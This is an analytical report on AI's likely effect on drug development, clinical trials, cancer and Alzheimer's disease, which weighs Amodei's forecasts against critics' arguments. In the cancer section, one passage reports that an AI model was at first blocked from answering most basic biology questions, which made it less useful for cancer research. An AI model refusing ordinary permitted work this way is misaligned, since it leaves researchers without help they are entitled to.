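Rentosertib fits the label better, because AI both chose its target and designed the molecule. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, is testing it against idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills patients two to four years after diagnosis. Existing drugs slow the scarring but don't reverse it. Insilico's software used patient tissue data and published research to rank a protein called TNIK first among possible targets of its type. Few others had tried to treat IPF by targeting TNIK.

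The Phase IIa trial enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China. Four groups took a placebo, 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day for 12 weeks (Insilico Medicine, 2026). *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* notes that patients also continued their usual medicines. The main aim was to check safety, and harmful events were about as common in every group. The most interesting result was that forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 mL in the placebo group.

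An improvement is striking in a disease where lung capacity normally only falls, but each group had only 17 or 18 patients. The trial's paper in *Nature Medicine* gives 95% intervals of 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the top dose and −116.1 to 75.6 mL for placebo. The difference between the two groups, about 119 mL, therefore has an interval of roughly zero to 240 mL. Lung capacity was also not the trial's main outcome. AJMC reports that coughing improved at the top dose, but the quality-of-life results were "largely inconclusive". It adds that the investigators wanted longer trials with more varied patients from around the world.

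In September 2026 Insilico Medicine announced the first dose in a Phase III trial of rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF). The company calls it the first Phase III trial of a drug from generative AI. The trial will compare rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks. A drug that reaches Phase III has about a 50% chance of approval (0.550 × 0.918). Rentosertib's chance is probably somewhat lower, because lung drugs have the worst record of any field and its Phase II trial was small and short. Three other IPF drugs, pamrevlumab, zinpentraxin alfa and ziritaxestat, looked promising in Phase II and then failed in Phase III. A fourth, nerandomilast, succeeded and won US approval in 2025.

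The schedule shows that AI has sped up the work before clinical trials, but not the trials themselves. Insilico chose TNIK at the end of 2019, and the drug reached Phase I in under 30 months. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reports plans to enrol the last patient by November 2028, have results by December 2029 and win approval by September 2030. That would be nearly 11 years from target to approval, only slightly better than the usual 12 to 15. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says that after the design stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic". Recruiting alone should take 26 months, more than twice as long as each patient's treatment, because each of the about 50 sites has to find one suitable patient every four months.

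### Could trials take one year?

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei speculated that once AI designs better drugs, "clinical trials will be much faster … let's say, they will take one year". Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that a drug's quality affects whether its trial succeeds, but the trial's length depends mostly on recruiting patients, satisfying regulators and waiting for the disease to run its course, even when everyone is confident in the drug.

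Her main example is osteoporosis, which weakens the bones. Removing a rat's ovaries causes bone loss much like the bone loss women have after menopause, and drugs that work in these rats usually work in women. Phase III trials for osteoporosis therefore succeed 83.7% of the time. Yet only two drugs are in late-stage development. Fractures are fairly rare even among people at high risk, so a trial needs 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

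Osteoporosis shows that trials can be long even when drug candidates are reliable. It is weaker evidence about why companies lost interest, because a new osteoporosis drug would also have to compete with cheap, effective existing ones.

Amodei has a better argument in a later essay. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, expects AI to produce drugs with larger effects, which can be tested in smaller trials. A drug that is almost certain to have a modest effect still needs a long trial, but a drug with a very large effect may not. For a trial with two equal groups and an 80% chance of detecting the benefit, the number of fractures that must occur is roughly

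31 / (ln r)²

where r is the fracture rate with the drug divided by the rate without it. Suppose 1% of untreated patients break a hip each year. If the drug prevents 30% of these fractures, r is 0.7 and the trial needs about 250 fractures, which means following 10,000 people for three years. If it prevents 70%, r is 0.3 and about 22 fractures are enough, so 3,400 people could provide the answer in one year.

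Safety testing does not shrink in the same way. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that harms one person in 1,000, a company must treat about 3,000 people. For drugs that people take for years to treat conditions that are not life-threatening, international guidelines call for data on about 1,500 people, at least 100 of them treated for a year. Some harms and benefits also take time to appear. Finishing all three phases in one year is therefore plausible for a drug that works dramatically against a fast-moving disease such as an aggressive cancer, where regulators accept more risk, but much less plausible for a drug meant to prevent a slow disease in healthy people.

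Teslo also doubts that AI will produce such good drugs without more human data. Today's models learn mostly from cell and animal data, which predict human responses imperfectly. Small early trials could supply better data, so slow trials also hold back the design of later drugs.

### Proposed reforms

Teslo and Amodei propose many of the same remedies, including more surrogate endpoints, which would let an osteoporosis trial, for example, measure bone density instead of waiting for fractures. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research that suggests surrogate endpoints encourage private investment. Private research investment was 112% higher for blood cancers, where the FDA relied on surrogates in about 92% of approvals, than for solid tumours, where it relied on them in about half. The study estimated that getting a drug to market one year sooner increases investment by 7% to 23%.

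A drug can improve the surrogate without helping the patient. In a trial published in 1990, fluoride raised bone density in the spine by 35% over four years, but it did not significantly reduce spinal fractures, and the women taking it had more fractures elsewhere. A surrogate can therefore be trusted only after many trials have shown that changes in it go with changes in the real outcome. Showing this for bone density and getting the measure qualified took 12 years. Teslo blames the delay on trial data scattered among companies, weak funding and a slow official process more than on a lack of scientific skill. AI could speed up the analysis if companies shared their data.

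Her second proposal is to start early trials faster. In Australia, an ethics committee reviews most early trials, and the company then only has to notify the regulator, which can still inspect or stop them. In the United States, the FDA and an ethics board both review the plans first. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that Australian sites can start dosing patients about twice as fast.

Amodei wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI predictions in place of some animal tests and dose comparisons. He also suggests synthetic control arms, in which data from earlier patients replace some or all of the placebo group. If half of the 320 patients in rentosertib's trial were due to get a placebo and Insilico didn't need to recruit them, recruiting might take 13 months instead of 26. But the earlier patients may differ from those in the new trial, which could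 make a drug look better or worse than it is. This is a smaller problem when the drug's effect is very large.

A faster final review can't save much time, because the FDA has already cut it from 26.6 months to 9.9 months since 1992. Meanwhile, trials have become longer. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that they lengthened again in 2025 and the average gap between one trial and the next grew by three months.

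The FDA began to address these delays in 2026. Prime Therapeutics' *Trending Topics & Drug Approvals* (2026) reports that two trials had started sending results to the agency in real time, and that it planned a larger pilot for the summer. This may shorten the wait between trial phases. The agency also continued to accept surrogates for rare diseases, and HCPLive's *FDA News Recap* (2026) notes that many of the rare-disease approvals in the first half of the year relied on them. In December 2025 the FDA had qualified its first AI tool for drug trials, AIM-NASH, which helps to assess liver disease. These steps are useful, but trials still have to recruit patients and follow them for long enough to see whether they get better.

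## Cancer

Cancer drugs have one of the lowest approval rates of any field of medicine, and even a successful drug usually helps only a small share of cancer patients. Tumours can also become resistant to a drug that worked at first.

### Why one cure is unlikely

A cancer starts when a cell accumulates enough genetic damage to keep dividing when it should stop. Damage to any of hundreds of genes can contribute, and it can happen in almost any type of cell, so doctors distinguish over 200 cancers. *Cancer has a surprising amount of detail* describes how pathologists first classified tumours by their appearance under a microscope. In 1960 researchers found the first genetic defect consistently linked to a particular cancer, the "Philadelphia chromosome" in chronic myeloid leukaemia. The drug imatinib, which US regulators approved in 2001, blocks the protein that this chromosome produces. Many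 patients who take it now live about as long as other people, but few common cancers depend so heavily on a single defect.

The cells within one tumour also differ, because they keep mutating as they divide. A tumour one centimetre across can contain a billion cells. If one cell in ten million resists a drug, the tumour has about 100 resistant cells before treatment starts. The drug kills the others, and the tumour grows back from those 100.

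Doctors can respond by combining drugs. If resistance to a second drug is equally rare and arises independently, only one cell in 100 trillion resists both, and a billion-cell tumour has about one chance in 100,000 of containing such a cell. In practice, some mutations protect a cell against several drugs, and patients can tolerate only so much treatment. Cancers can also resist newer therapies such as CAR-T, in which doctors reprogram a patient's immune cells to attack a marker on the cancer cells, often CD19. Some leukaemias return because a few cells had stopped displaying CD19.

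Most people who die of cancer die because it has spread. A surgeon can remove one tumour but not hundreds of microscopic ones in the liver, bones and brain. Cells can leave a tumour before anyone detects it, then lie dormant for years.

### Why death rates have fallen

The age-adjusted US death rate from cancer peaked in 1991 at about 215 per 100,000 people and had fallen 34%, to about 142, by 2022. Using statistical models, Katrina Goddard and colleagues at the US National Cancer Institute estimated that prevention, screening and treatment together avoided 5.94 million deaths from five common cancers between 1975 and 2020, and that prevention and screening accounted for 80% of these.

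| Cancer | US deaths avoided, 1975–2020 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lung | 3.45 million | Less smoking (98%) |
| Breast | 1.03 million | Better treatment (75%) |
| Colorectal | 0.94 million | Screening and removal of early growths (79%) |
| Prostate | 0.36 million | Screening (56%) |
| Cervical | 0.16 million | Screening and removal of early growths (nearly all) |

Treatment has probably done more for some cancers not in the table, such as leukaemia. But over half of the avoided deaths came from people smoking less, which required no new drug. Lung cancer still kills more people in the United States than any other cancer, and smoking causes most of those deaths.

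### What a 95% fall would require

The 95% fall that Amodei thinks possible applies to new cases as well as deaths. At the 2% yearly decline he cites, the number of years n that deaths would take to fall that far comes from

0.98ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148

Cutting the cancer death rate by 95% in ten years would require a decline of about 26% a year (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). If new treatments took five years to reach patients, the death rate would have to fall by 45% a year for the other five.

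Amodei's 2% is also a little high. The decline has averaged about 1.3% a year since 1991, and at that rate a 95% fall would take more than 220 years. Even at 2%, fitting the next 50 to 100 years of progress into a decade would cut deaths by only 64% to 87%. To reach 95%, AI would therefore have to do better against cancer than his overall speed-up implies.

It would also have to succeed against the hardest cancers. About 600,000 Americans die of cancer each year, so a 95% fall would leave about 30,000 deaths. Pancreatic cancer alone kills about 50,000, so eliminating every other cancer would not be enough to reach the target.

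The new treatments would also have to reach nearly everyone. Hepatitis C is a counterexample to Amodei's argument that medicines, once developed, are generally used successfully. *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* (Demsas, 2026) links to evidence that modern drugs cure about 95% of the hepatitis C patients who take them, but that about two thirds of patients don't get proper treatment. At those rates, the drugs cure about 32% of all patients.

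Reducing new cases by 95% is harder still, because curing people doesn't stop others from falling ill. The US rate of new cases has been roughly flat for the past decade. Amodei hopes for very selective drugs that stop a cancer early. Many people who feel well would have to take them, so companies would need large, long trials to show that the drugs are safe. Many of the people who would otherwise die of cancer in 2036 already have a tumour, so prevention alone would come too late for them.

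### AI in breast screening

In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard method or to one in which AI first scored each scan for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, and they did 44% fewer readings. False alarms were about equally common in the two groups.

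Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due. Demsas links to a report that AI reduced these by 12%. The trial's paper in *The Lancet* gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial is good evidence that AI can save radiologists a lot of time without missing more cancers, but it does not yet show that AI saves lives.

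In the German PRAIM study of about 463,000 women, radiologists who used AI found nearly 18% more cancers. They chose when to use it, so the result is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide.

Demsas argues that catching many types of cancer early would take us much of the way to a cure. About 99% of women whose breast cancer has not spread survive for five years, compared with about a third of those whose cancer has spread to distant organs. Part of this gap arises because survival is measured from diagnosis, so an earlier diagnosis lengthens measured survival even if the patient lives no longer. Early detection can also fail to save lives. In a British trial of about 200,000 women, screening for ovarian cancer with a yearly blood test, followed by scans where needed, found more early cancers but did not significantly reduce deaths.

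Better screening for one cancer would also have a limited effect on total cancer deaths. Trials suggest that inviting women to mammograms cuts breast cancer deaths by about 20%. If AI brought a second reduction of that size, total US cancer deaths would fall by only about 1.4%, because breast cancer causes about 7% of them. Getting more people screened might help as much as better software, since about a quarter of US adults were behind on recommended screening in 2021.

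### The Moderna–Merck vaccine

The most impressive recent cancer result involving some AI comes from intismeran, a vaccine that Moderna and Merck make separately for each patient. Unlike most vaccines, it treats people who already have the disease. A laboratory sequences DNA from the patient's tumour and blood to find the tumour's mutations. Some of these mutations produce abnormal protein fragments called neoantigens, which the immune system can learn to recognise. Software picks up to 34 neoantigens, and Moderna makes a strand of mRNA that the patient's cells use to produce them.

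*Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%* (Steinzor, 2026) reports the Phase III results. Surgeons had completely removed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from each of the 1,137 patients. Two thirds received the vaccine and pembrolizumab, a standard drug that helps the immune system attack tumours. The rest received pembrolizumab and a placebo.

| Result | Vaccine and pembrolizumab | Placebo and pembrolizumab |
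|---|---|---|
| Alive without recurrence at two years | 82.2% | 70.0% |
| Alive without distant spread at two years | 88.5% | 80.2% |
| Severe side effects from treatment | 14.2% | 13.4% |

The risk of recurrence or death was 42% lower with the vaccine, with a 95% interval from 25% to 55%. Doctors would need to vaccinate about eight such patients to prevent one recurrence or death within two years. The groups did about equally well for the first six months, which makes sense if the immune system needs the full course of injections. It is too early to know whether vaccinated patients live longer.

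Moderna's shares still fell 21%, partly because an earlier trial had shown a 49% reduction. The ASCO Post's *INTerpath-001 Trial of mRNA-Based Individualized Neoantigen Therapy...* reports a wide interval for that estimate, from 11% to 71%, so the new result does not contradict it. Analysts at RBC raised a more serious concern, that giving existing immunotherapy before surgery might work about as well for less money.

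AI's share of the credit is hard to measure. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Machine Learning–Designed Individualized Neoantigen Therapy Improves Recurrence-Free Survival in Resected Melanoma* (2026) describes the design tool as a "deterministic machine learning bioinformatic algorithm", which is much narrower than a general AI scientist. Holen (2023) says in *Advancing the Fight Against Cancer through mRNA & AI*, a post on Moderna's website, that another algorithm schedules production so that each patient's doses arrive on time. Scientific American also credits cheaper genetic sequencing, better knowledge of the immune system and the advances in vaccine production that came with COVID. Moderna and Merck had been working together on the project since about 2016, years before ChatGPT was released.

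Some indirect evidence suggests that the software chooses targets well. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) reports that in the earlier trial the vaccine reduced risk by 41% in patients whose tumours had few mutations and 35% in those whose tumours had many. One might expect the opposite, because tumours with few mutations offer fewer targets. Ryan Sullivan, who presented the data, suggested that an efficient algorithm could explain the result, but the trial had only 157 patients, so chance could also explain it. A direct test would compare vaccines designed with the algorithm against vaccines designed with a simpler way of choosing targets, but both Moderna–Merck trials compared the vaccine with no vaccine.

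Researchers are running at least 50 trials of personalised mRNA vaccines against more than 20 types of cancer, according to Scientific American. Success in melanoma doesn't guarantee success in other cancers, because melanoma usually has many mutations and often responds to immunotherapy.

### AI-designed cancer drugs

The evidence for AI in drug design is more limited. One of the more advanced candidates, RLY-2608, targets a mutation found in many breast cancers. Relay Therapeutics designed it with the help of long computer simulations of how a protein moves. In an early trial without a comparison group, half of the patients who took it with a hormone drug went at least 10.3 months before their cancer grew or they died. Relay began a Phase III trial in 2025. As with zasocitinib, people may disagree about whether drugs designed by simulation count as AI-discovered.

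AI might help most with proteins that chemists have so far failed to target. Demsas mentions two, c-Myc and p53, that researchers have been trying to drug for decades. The c-Myc protein has no stable pocket for a drug to fit into. Since p53 normally suppresses tumours, a drug would have to restore its function instead of blocking it.

Even a drug that works against such a target may not cure the cancer. Chemists spent decades trying to block KRAS, a protein that drives many lung cancers, and the FDA approved the first drug to do so, sotorasib, in 2021. In its Phase III trial, patients taking it went a median of 5.6 months before their cancer grew or they died, compared with 4.5 months on chemotherapy, and they did not live longer overall. Tumours usually became resistant to the drug.

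### The case against a near-term cure

Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, argues in an interview with the Center for Humane Technology that a lack of intelligence is not the main obstacle in cancer research. She also sets out her case in an essay, *AI vs Cancer* (2026). By some estimates, medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and now takes 73 days, yet she says that approvals of new treatments have stayed flat. Science already has more researchers than it has laboratories for.

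This argument is weaker than it sounds. A doubling of "knowledge" largely reflects the number of publications, which is a poor measure of how many good ideas they contain. FDA approvals of new drugs have also risen, from about 24 a year in the 2000s to nearly 50 a year in the past decade.

Her points about evidence are stronger. Over 90% of treatments that look promising in mice fail in people, and the United States has no shared national database of cancer genetics and scans that researchers can easily use. AI can produce more candidate drugs without increasing the number of patients or tumour samples available to test them on. Many cancer trials also have to follow people for five or six years. She contrasts this with COVID, where symptoms appeared within days of infection and vaccine developers could build on a decade of earlier work.

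Javorsky also objects to the cost, comparing over $540 billion of spending on advanced AI and its infrastructure in 2026 with the National Cancer Institute's $7.2 billion budget. Investors would probably not have given most of that $540 billion to cancer research, so the comparison is better evidence of priorities than of money taken from patients. She is enthusiastic about narrower uses of AI, such as predicting which drugs will be toxic and lowering the price of CAR-T therapy, currently about $400,000.

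Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley whom Amodei once mentored, has an inherited mutation that greatly raises her risk of cancer. In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (The Atlantic, June 2026), she writes that AI is strongest where it can generate unlimited data, experiment freely and see exactly what happens. Mathematics and coding come close to these conditions, but experimenting freely on cancer patients would be unethical. The mathematical results of that autumn fit her argument well.

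Pierson also thinks researchers have yet to make full use of existing AI, and that safety problems can get in the way. Anthropic at first blocked its Fable 5 model from answering most basic biology questions, for fear that someone might use it to make bioweapons. This restriction made it less useful for cancer research than weaker models. Pierson is certain that AI will contribute to a cure, but she would accept a delay to give society more time to manage AI's other effects.

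### How partial gains could add up

The best reply to Javorsky and Pierson is that progress against cancer doesn't depend on a single cure. In the early 1960s, fewer than 10% of children with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia survived long term, and about 90% do now. Doctors achieved most of this improvement by running successive trials to find better combinations and doses of drugs, many of them old. AI could help choose which combinations to test, for many cancers at once.

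Progress could come first in cancers where trials produce results quickly. In multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, sensitive tests can look for remaining cancer cells within about a year of treatment. In 2024 the FDA's advisers voted 12 to 0 in favour of using this measure to support faster approvals. Pancreatic cancer that has spread usually kills within a year, so trials can measure survival directly. By the formula in the previous section, a trial of a drug that halved the death rate would need only about 65 deaths to show that it worked. A very good drug could therefore be tested quickly, even though this cancer is among the hardest to treat. Some breast cancers, by contrast, return after more than ten years.

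Gains from prevention, screening and treatment also multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over ten years prevention cut the death rate by 15%, screening cut the remaining rate by 10%, and treatment cut the rate after that by 40%. The death rate would be 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.60, or about 46% of its old level. It would have fallen by 54%, or about 7.5% a year, several times faster than the current trend. This would save hundreds of thousands of American lives a year, but the death rate would still be about nine times what it would be after Amodei's 95% reduction.

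## Alzheimer's disease

Researchers can seldom take brain tissue from a living person with Alzheimer's disease, whereas oncologists can remove a tumour and study it. The damage also begins 15 to 25 years before symptoms, according to *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine* (Guth, 2026), a critical review of 567 trials. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and showing that a treatment prevents the disease can take most of a decade.

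### Disputed causes

People who die with Alzheimer's have clumps of a protein fragment called amyloid-beta between their neurons and tangles of another protein, tau, inside them. In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins proposed the amyloid hypothesis, that amyloid builds up first and causes the tangles, the loss of neurons and the dementia.

The best evidence for the amyloid hypothesis comes from genetics. Mutations in three genes, all involved in making amyloid, cause a rare inherited form of the disease that usually starts before age 65. *Alzheimer's Disease, and Breast and Prostate Cancer Research* reports that people with two copies of a gene variant called APOE4 are nearly 15 times more likely to develop the common late form. APOE4 affects how the brain clears amyloid, but it also affects how cells handle fats. Geneticists have linked 75 regions of the genome to Alzheimer's and related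 dementias, according to *AI-enabled drug repurposing in Alzheimer's disease* (Li and Gozes, 2026). Many of these regions contain immune genes, which suggests that inflammation helps drive the disease.

Amyloid alone doesn't explain Alzheimer's disease. Guth cites a 2013 study in which a third of people without dementia had as much amyloid and tau as patients did. Tau tangles also correlate with symptom severity more closely than amyloid does. Amyloid may well start the process, while tau, inflammation and blood vessel health determine who becomes ill and when. In that case, removing amyloid after symptoms appear would help only a little.

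Mice have been a poor guide to whether Alzheimer's drugs will work in people. Researchers usually give them human mutations from the rare inherited form of the disease. The mice develop plaques but few tangles, and they lose few neurons. *A strategy for developing new treatment paradigms for neuropsychiatric and neurocognitive symptoms* adds that laboratory animals lack the genetic variety of patients and don't take the other medicines that older people take. Many drugs that cleared amyloid helped these mice and then failed in people.

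### Slowing, preventing and restoring

Lecanemab and donanemab, two antibodies that clear amyloid, slow decline in people with early symptoms. US regulators approved them in 2023 and 2024. Older drugs such as donepezil ease symptoms for a while without affecting the underlying disease.

No drug is approved to prevent Alzheimer's. The Alzheimer's Association's *Alzheimer's Disease Drug Development Pipeline is Growing in Size, Number and Variety* (2026) notes that no treatment aimed at the disease itself is approved for moderate or severe dementia. Restoring lost function would be even harder, because a treatment would have to replace dead neurons and rebuild the connections that held a person's memories.

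### The main trials

Most recent trials use the CDR-SB (Clinical Dementia Rating Sum of Boxes) scale. A clinician rates six areas, such as memory and personal care, from 0 to 3 each. The total runs from 0 to 18, and higher scores mean worse impairment. Everyone in the four Phase III trials below had early symptoms and amyloid in the brain.

| Drug and trial | People and length | Decline compared with placebo | 95% interval |
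|---|---|---|---|
| Lecanemab, Clarity AD | 1,795 for 18 months | 0.45 points less (27%) | 0.23 to 0.67 less |
| Donanemab, TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2 | 1,736 for 76 weeks | 0.70 points less (29%) | 0.45 to 0.95 less |
| Semaglutide, evoke | 1,855 for 104 weeks | 0.08 points less | 0.35 less to 0.20 more |
| Semaglutide, evoke+ | 1,953 for 104 weeks | 0.10 points more | 0.17 less to 0.38 more |

Donanemab slowed decline by 22% on its trial's main measure, which was a different scale. Both antibodies can cause brain swelling, which scans showed in 12.6% of people on lecanemab and 24% of those on donanemab, compared with about 2% on placebo. Most people with swelling had no symptoms, but investigators linked three deaths in the donanemab trial to swelling or bleeding in the brain.

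Diabetics who take semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug, had seemed less likely to develop Alzheimer's. The 2025 trials of semaglutide as an Alzheimer's treatment were large enough to rule out even a benefit as small as lecanemab's. They did not test whether the drug prevents the disease in healthy people.

The most promising new result is for diranersen, which reduces the production of tau. *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026) reports that in a Phase II trial, people who received 60 mg twice a year declined 38% less over 96 weeks than those first assigned to placebo, a difference of 1.09 points. Higher doses worked less well, according to pharmaphorum's *Mixed results for experimental Alzheimer's therapies at CTAD* (2026), which is odd if lowering tau helps. The higher doses may have done some harm, or the 60 mg group may have been lucky, since the best of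 several groups tends to look better than it is. A Phase III trial should start in 2027.

Trontinemab is a newer anti-amyloid antibody with an added part that helps it cross from the blood into the brain. Its developer, Roche (2026), reports that it removed amyloid rapidly in an early trial, but no one yet knows whether it slows decline more than older antibodies do.

### Whether the effects are large enough to matter

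In 2012 the US government set a goal of preventing and effectively treating Alzheimer's by 2025. Whether the antibodies lecanemab and donanemab count as effective treatment is still in dispute. If decline is steady, people on lecanemab were about as impaired after 18 months as people on placebo were after 13, a delay of about five months. The delay with donanemab is similar. A patient on either drug would still get worse and could not tell how fast they would have declined without it.

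Guth calls the clinical significance of this benefit "dubious", citing an analysis by Lanctôt and colleagues that found that even stopping the disease completely would not meet published thresholds for a meaningful change on CDR-SB in mild dementia. But this finding counts at least as much against the thresholds. People on placebo in the lecanemab trial worsened by only 1.66 points on average, so slowing their decline could not have produced a two-point difference. Failing to meet such a threshold therefore doesn't show that a drug with a modest effect is useless.

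Jeffrey Cummings, who leads an annual review of Alzheimer's trials, says Alzheimer's is "no longer an untreatable disease". Supporters of the antibodies expect the benefit to grow with time. Pharmaphorum reports that people who took lecanemab continuously for five years had a 36% lower risk of progressing to the next stage of the disease than untreated people in other studies. The comparison was not randomised, and people who stay on a drug for five years may have been doing better anyway.

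Five more months of managing one's own money and recognising friends are valuable, but treatment requires regular infusions and repeated scans, and it can cause brain swelling. Whether the benefit justifies the burden and risk depends on the patient. The risk of swelling is highest for people with two copies of APOE4. The case for the drugs would be much stronger if a randomised trial showed the gap between treated and untreated patients still widening after several years.

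### The failure rate and the 2026 pipeline

The often-quoted failure rate of 99.6% comes from *Alzheimer's disease drug-development pipeline* (Cummings, Morstorf and Zhong, 2014). They counted 244 compounds in trials between 2002 and 2012. Regulators approved one, memantine, which treats symptoms. The count left out 14 compounds still in Phase III but treated those still in Phases I and II as failures, so the true failure rate was probably somewhat lower. Li and Gozes cite a later review that found two successes and 98 failures in Phases II and III, a success rate of 2.0% compared with 17.8% across all fields of medicine. Neither review includes lecanemab or donanemab.

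At the start of 2026, companies and universities were testing 158 drugs in 192 trials, according to the Alzheimer's Association. Of these, 36 were in Phase III, 84 in Phase II and 45 in Phase I, with a few in more than one phase. At a 2% success rate, two or three of the roughly 120 drugs in Phases II and III would win approval. The rate may now be higher, because researchers can confirm that participants have amyloid before enrolling them. In some earlier antibody trials, about a quarter of participants did not have it.

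The share of drugs aimed at amyloid has fallen from a third in 2016 to about a fifth. This partly addresses Guth's complaint that companies and grant panels focused on amyloid for too long. But he also finds that drugs with other targets failed almost as often, so trying a wider range of targets may not be enough.

### Why prevention takes so long to prove

Suppose that 1% of healthy people aged about 70 develop Alzheimer's dementia each year, and that a drug prevents 30% of these cases. The formula used earlier for hip fractures, 31 / (ln 0.7)², gives about 244 cases of dementia that must occur before the trial can show a benefit. With half the participants on placebo, the average rate of onset is 0.85% a year, so the trial needs

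244 / 0.0085 ≈ 28,700 person-years

or about 5,700 people for five years. Deaths and dropouts would push the number higher.

Enrolling more people shortens such a trial only up to a point. Someone who will develop symptoms next year already has extensive damage, and a drug that stops the earliest changes may not help them. If the benefit takes three years to appear, a two-year trial will miss it even with 50,000 participants.

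Blood tests can reduce the number of people a trial needs. The p-tau217 test measures a form of tau that rises in the blood as amyloid builds up in the brain. If healthy people who test positive develop dementia at 4% a year instead of 1%, the trial needs about 7,200 person-years, or about 1,400 people followed for five years. If one volunteer in five tests positive, researchers would have to test about 7,000 people, which is far cheaper with blood samples than with brain scans.

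This report's test for "solved" requires a treatment that cuts new cases by 80%. A trial of such a treatment would need only about 12 cases of dementia to show a benefit. If the drug worked straight away, a trial of a few hundred people who tested positive could reach that number within two or three years. Regulators would still want safety data from many more people.

Using p-tau217 as a surrogate endpoint would save more time, because a trial might give a result after a year. But a drug can improve markers without slowing patients' decline. In the semaglutide trials, patients on the drug declined just as fast as those on placebo, although its maker, Novo Nordisk, reported small improvements in their Alzheimer's markers. Researchers don't yet have a drug that both lowers p-tau217 and prevents dementia, so they can't rely on a drop in p-tau217 to show that a drug prevents dementia.

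Doctors already use the p-tau217 blood test to look for amyloid in people with symptoms, and the TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 trial is testing donanemab in people without them, as Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (2026) explains. PrevenTRON, a trial of trontinemab, is using the same blood test to find healthy participants aged 55 to 80. Its results are expected in 2028, according to Dementia Community's *English NHS Trust opens UK recruitment for the PrevenTRON study*. Recruitment was still open in October 2026, so the last people to join would have had little more than two years of treatment when the results come out.

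Evidence from earlier attempts at prevention is mixed. In the A4 trial, 1,169 healthy people with amyloid took either the antibody solanezumab or a placebo for about four and a half years, and the drug did not slow their decline. Solanezumab doesn't clear existing plaques, so an antibody that does might still work. Guth puts more weight on a small study of another antibody, gantenerumab, in families with the inherited form of the disease. The 22 people treated longest developed symptoms at about half the expected rate, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 73% reduction to a 3% increase, and the study had no placebo group at that stage.

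### What AI contributes now

AI has been most productive at suggesting existing drugs that might work against Alzheimer's. A review of 124 studies, which Li and Gozes cite, counted 573 suggestions, many of them from computer analysis. Li and Gozes found no computer-suggested drug that had later succeeded in a Phase III trial for the disease.

Some of the suggestions are hard to interpret. One group mapped how proteins interact, picked out sildenafil (Viagra), then searched 7.23 million insurance records and found 69% fewer Alzheimer's diagnoses among people who took it. Li and Gozes consider an effect of that size implausible, and nobody has tested sildenafil against Alzheimer's in a randomised trial. A related drug, mirodenafil, missed its main goal in a Phase III trial of 1,535 people, pharmaphorum reports, but that trial did not directly test the sildenafil prediction.

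When researchers asked GPT-4 for the most promising candidates, it mostly named drugs that scientists had already often discussed for Alzheimer's. In medical records, people taking one of them, metformin, had a 33% lower risk of the disease. But medical records also looked promising for semaglutide. In one British study, its class of drugs showed almost no benefit among everyone who started treatment, but a 21% lower risk among those who kept taking it. This difference may partly be because people who keep taking a medicine are often healthier to begin with.

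One AI system found compounds that improved memory in worms and mice, but none has reached human trials. AI might also help choose patients for drug trials. Researchers at Cambridge used a model to sort participants in a failed trial by how fast they were likely to decline, and found that the drug had slowed decline by 46% in those expected to decline more slowly. They did this analysis after the trial had ended, so a new trial would have to confirm the result.

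Radiologists can already use AI software to look for swelling and bleeding in patients on the antibodies. This makes treatment safer but doesn't make the drugs more effective. The p-tau217 test, probably the most useful recent advance in measurement, came mainly from better laboratory chemistry.

### Amodei's case for a simple intervention

Amodei thinks Alzheimer's is "exactly the type of problem" that better measurement can solve. He argues that biologists have struggled to isolate the cause, that AI could invent tools to do so, and that a fairly simple intervention might then prevent the disease.

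Some evidence suggests that simple measures can help. The New York Review of Books notes that new dementia diagnoses, adjusted for age, have been falling in some countries, probably because of better blood-pressure control and more exercise. Wales provided an unusually good natural experiment when it offered a shingles vaccine only to people born on or after 2 September 1933. Researchers compared people born just before and just after that date, and estimated that the vaccine cut dementia diagnoses by about a fifth over seven years. The two groups differed in age by only weeks, so healthier habits can't easily explain the result. However, the estimate covers all types of dementia, not just Alzheimer's, and a fifth is far below the 80% in this report's test.

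The record on measurement is less encouraging. Scientists have been able to see amyloid in living brains since the early 2000s, and tau for over a decade. These scans improved trials and showed how early the disease begins, but they did not settle what causes it or reveal a simple way to prevent it. Amodei could reply that scans show only where proteins have collected, and that AI might find a way to watch individual cells malfunction. That is possible, but even if a new measurement showed what happens before dementia, researchers would still have to treat people and wait to learn whether changing that process prevents dementia.

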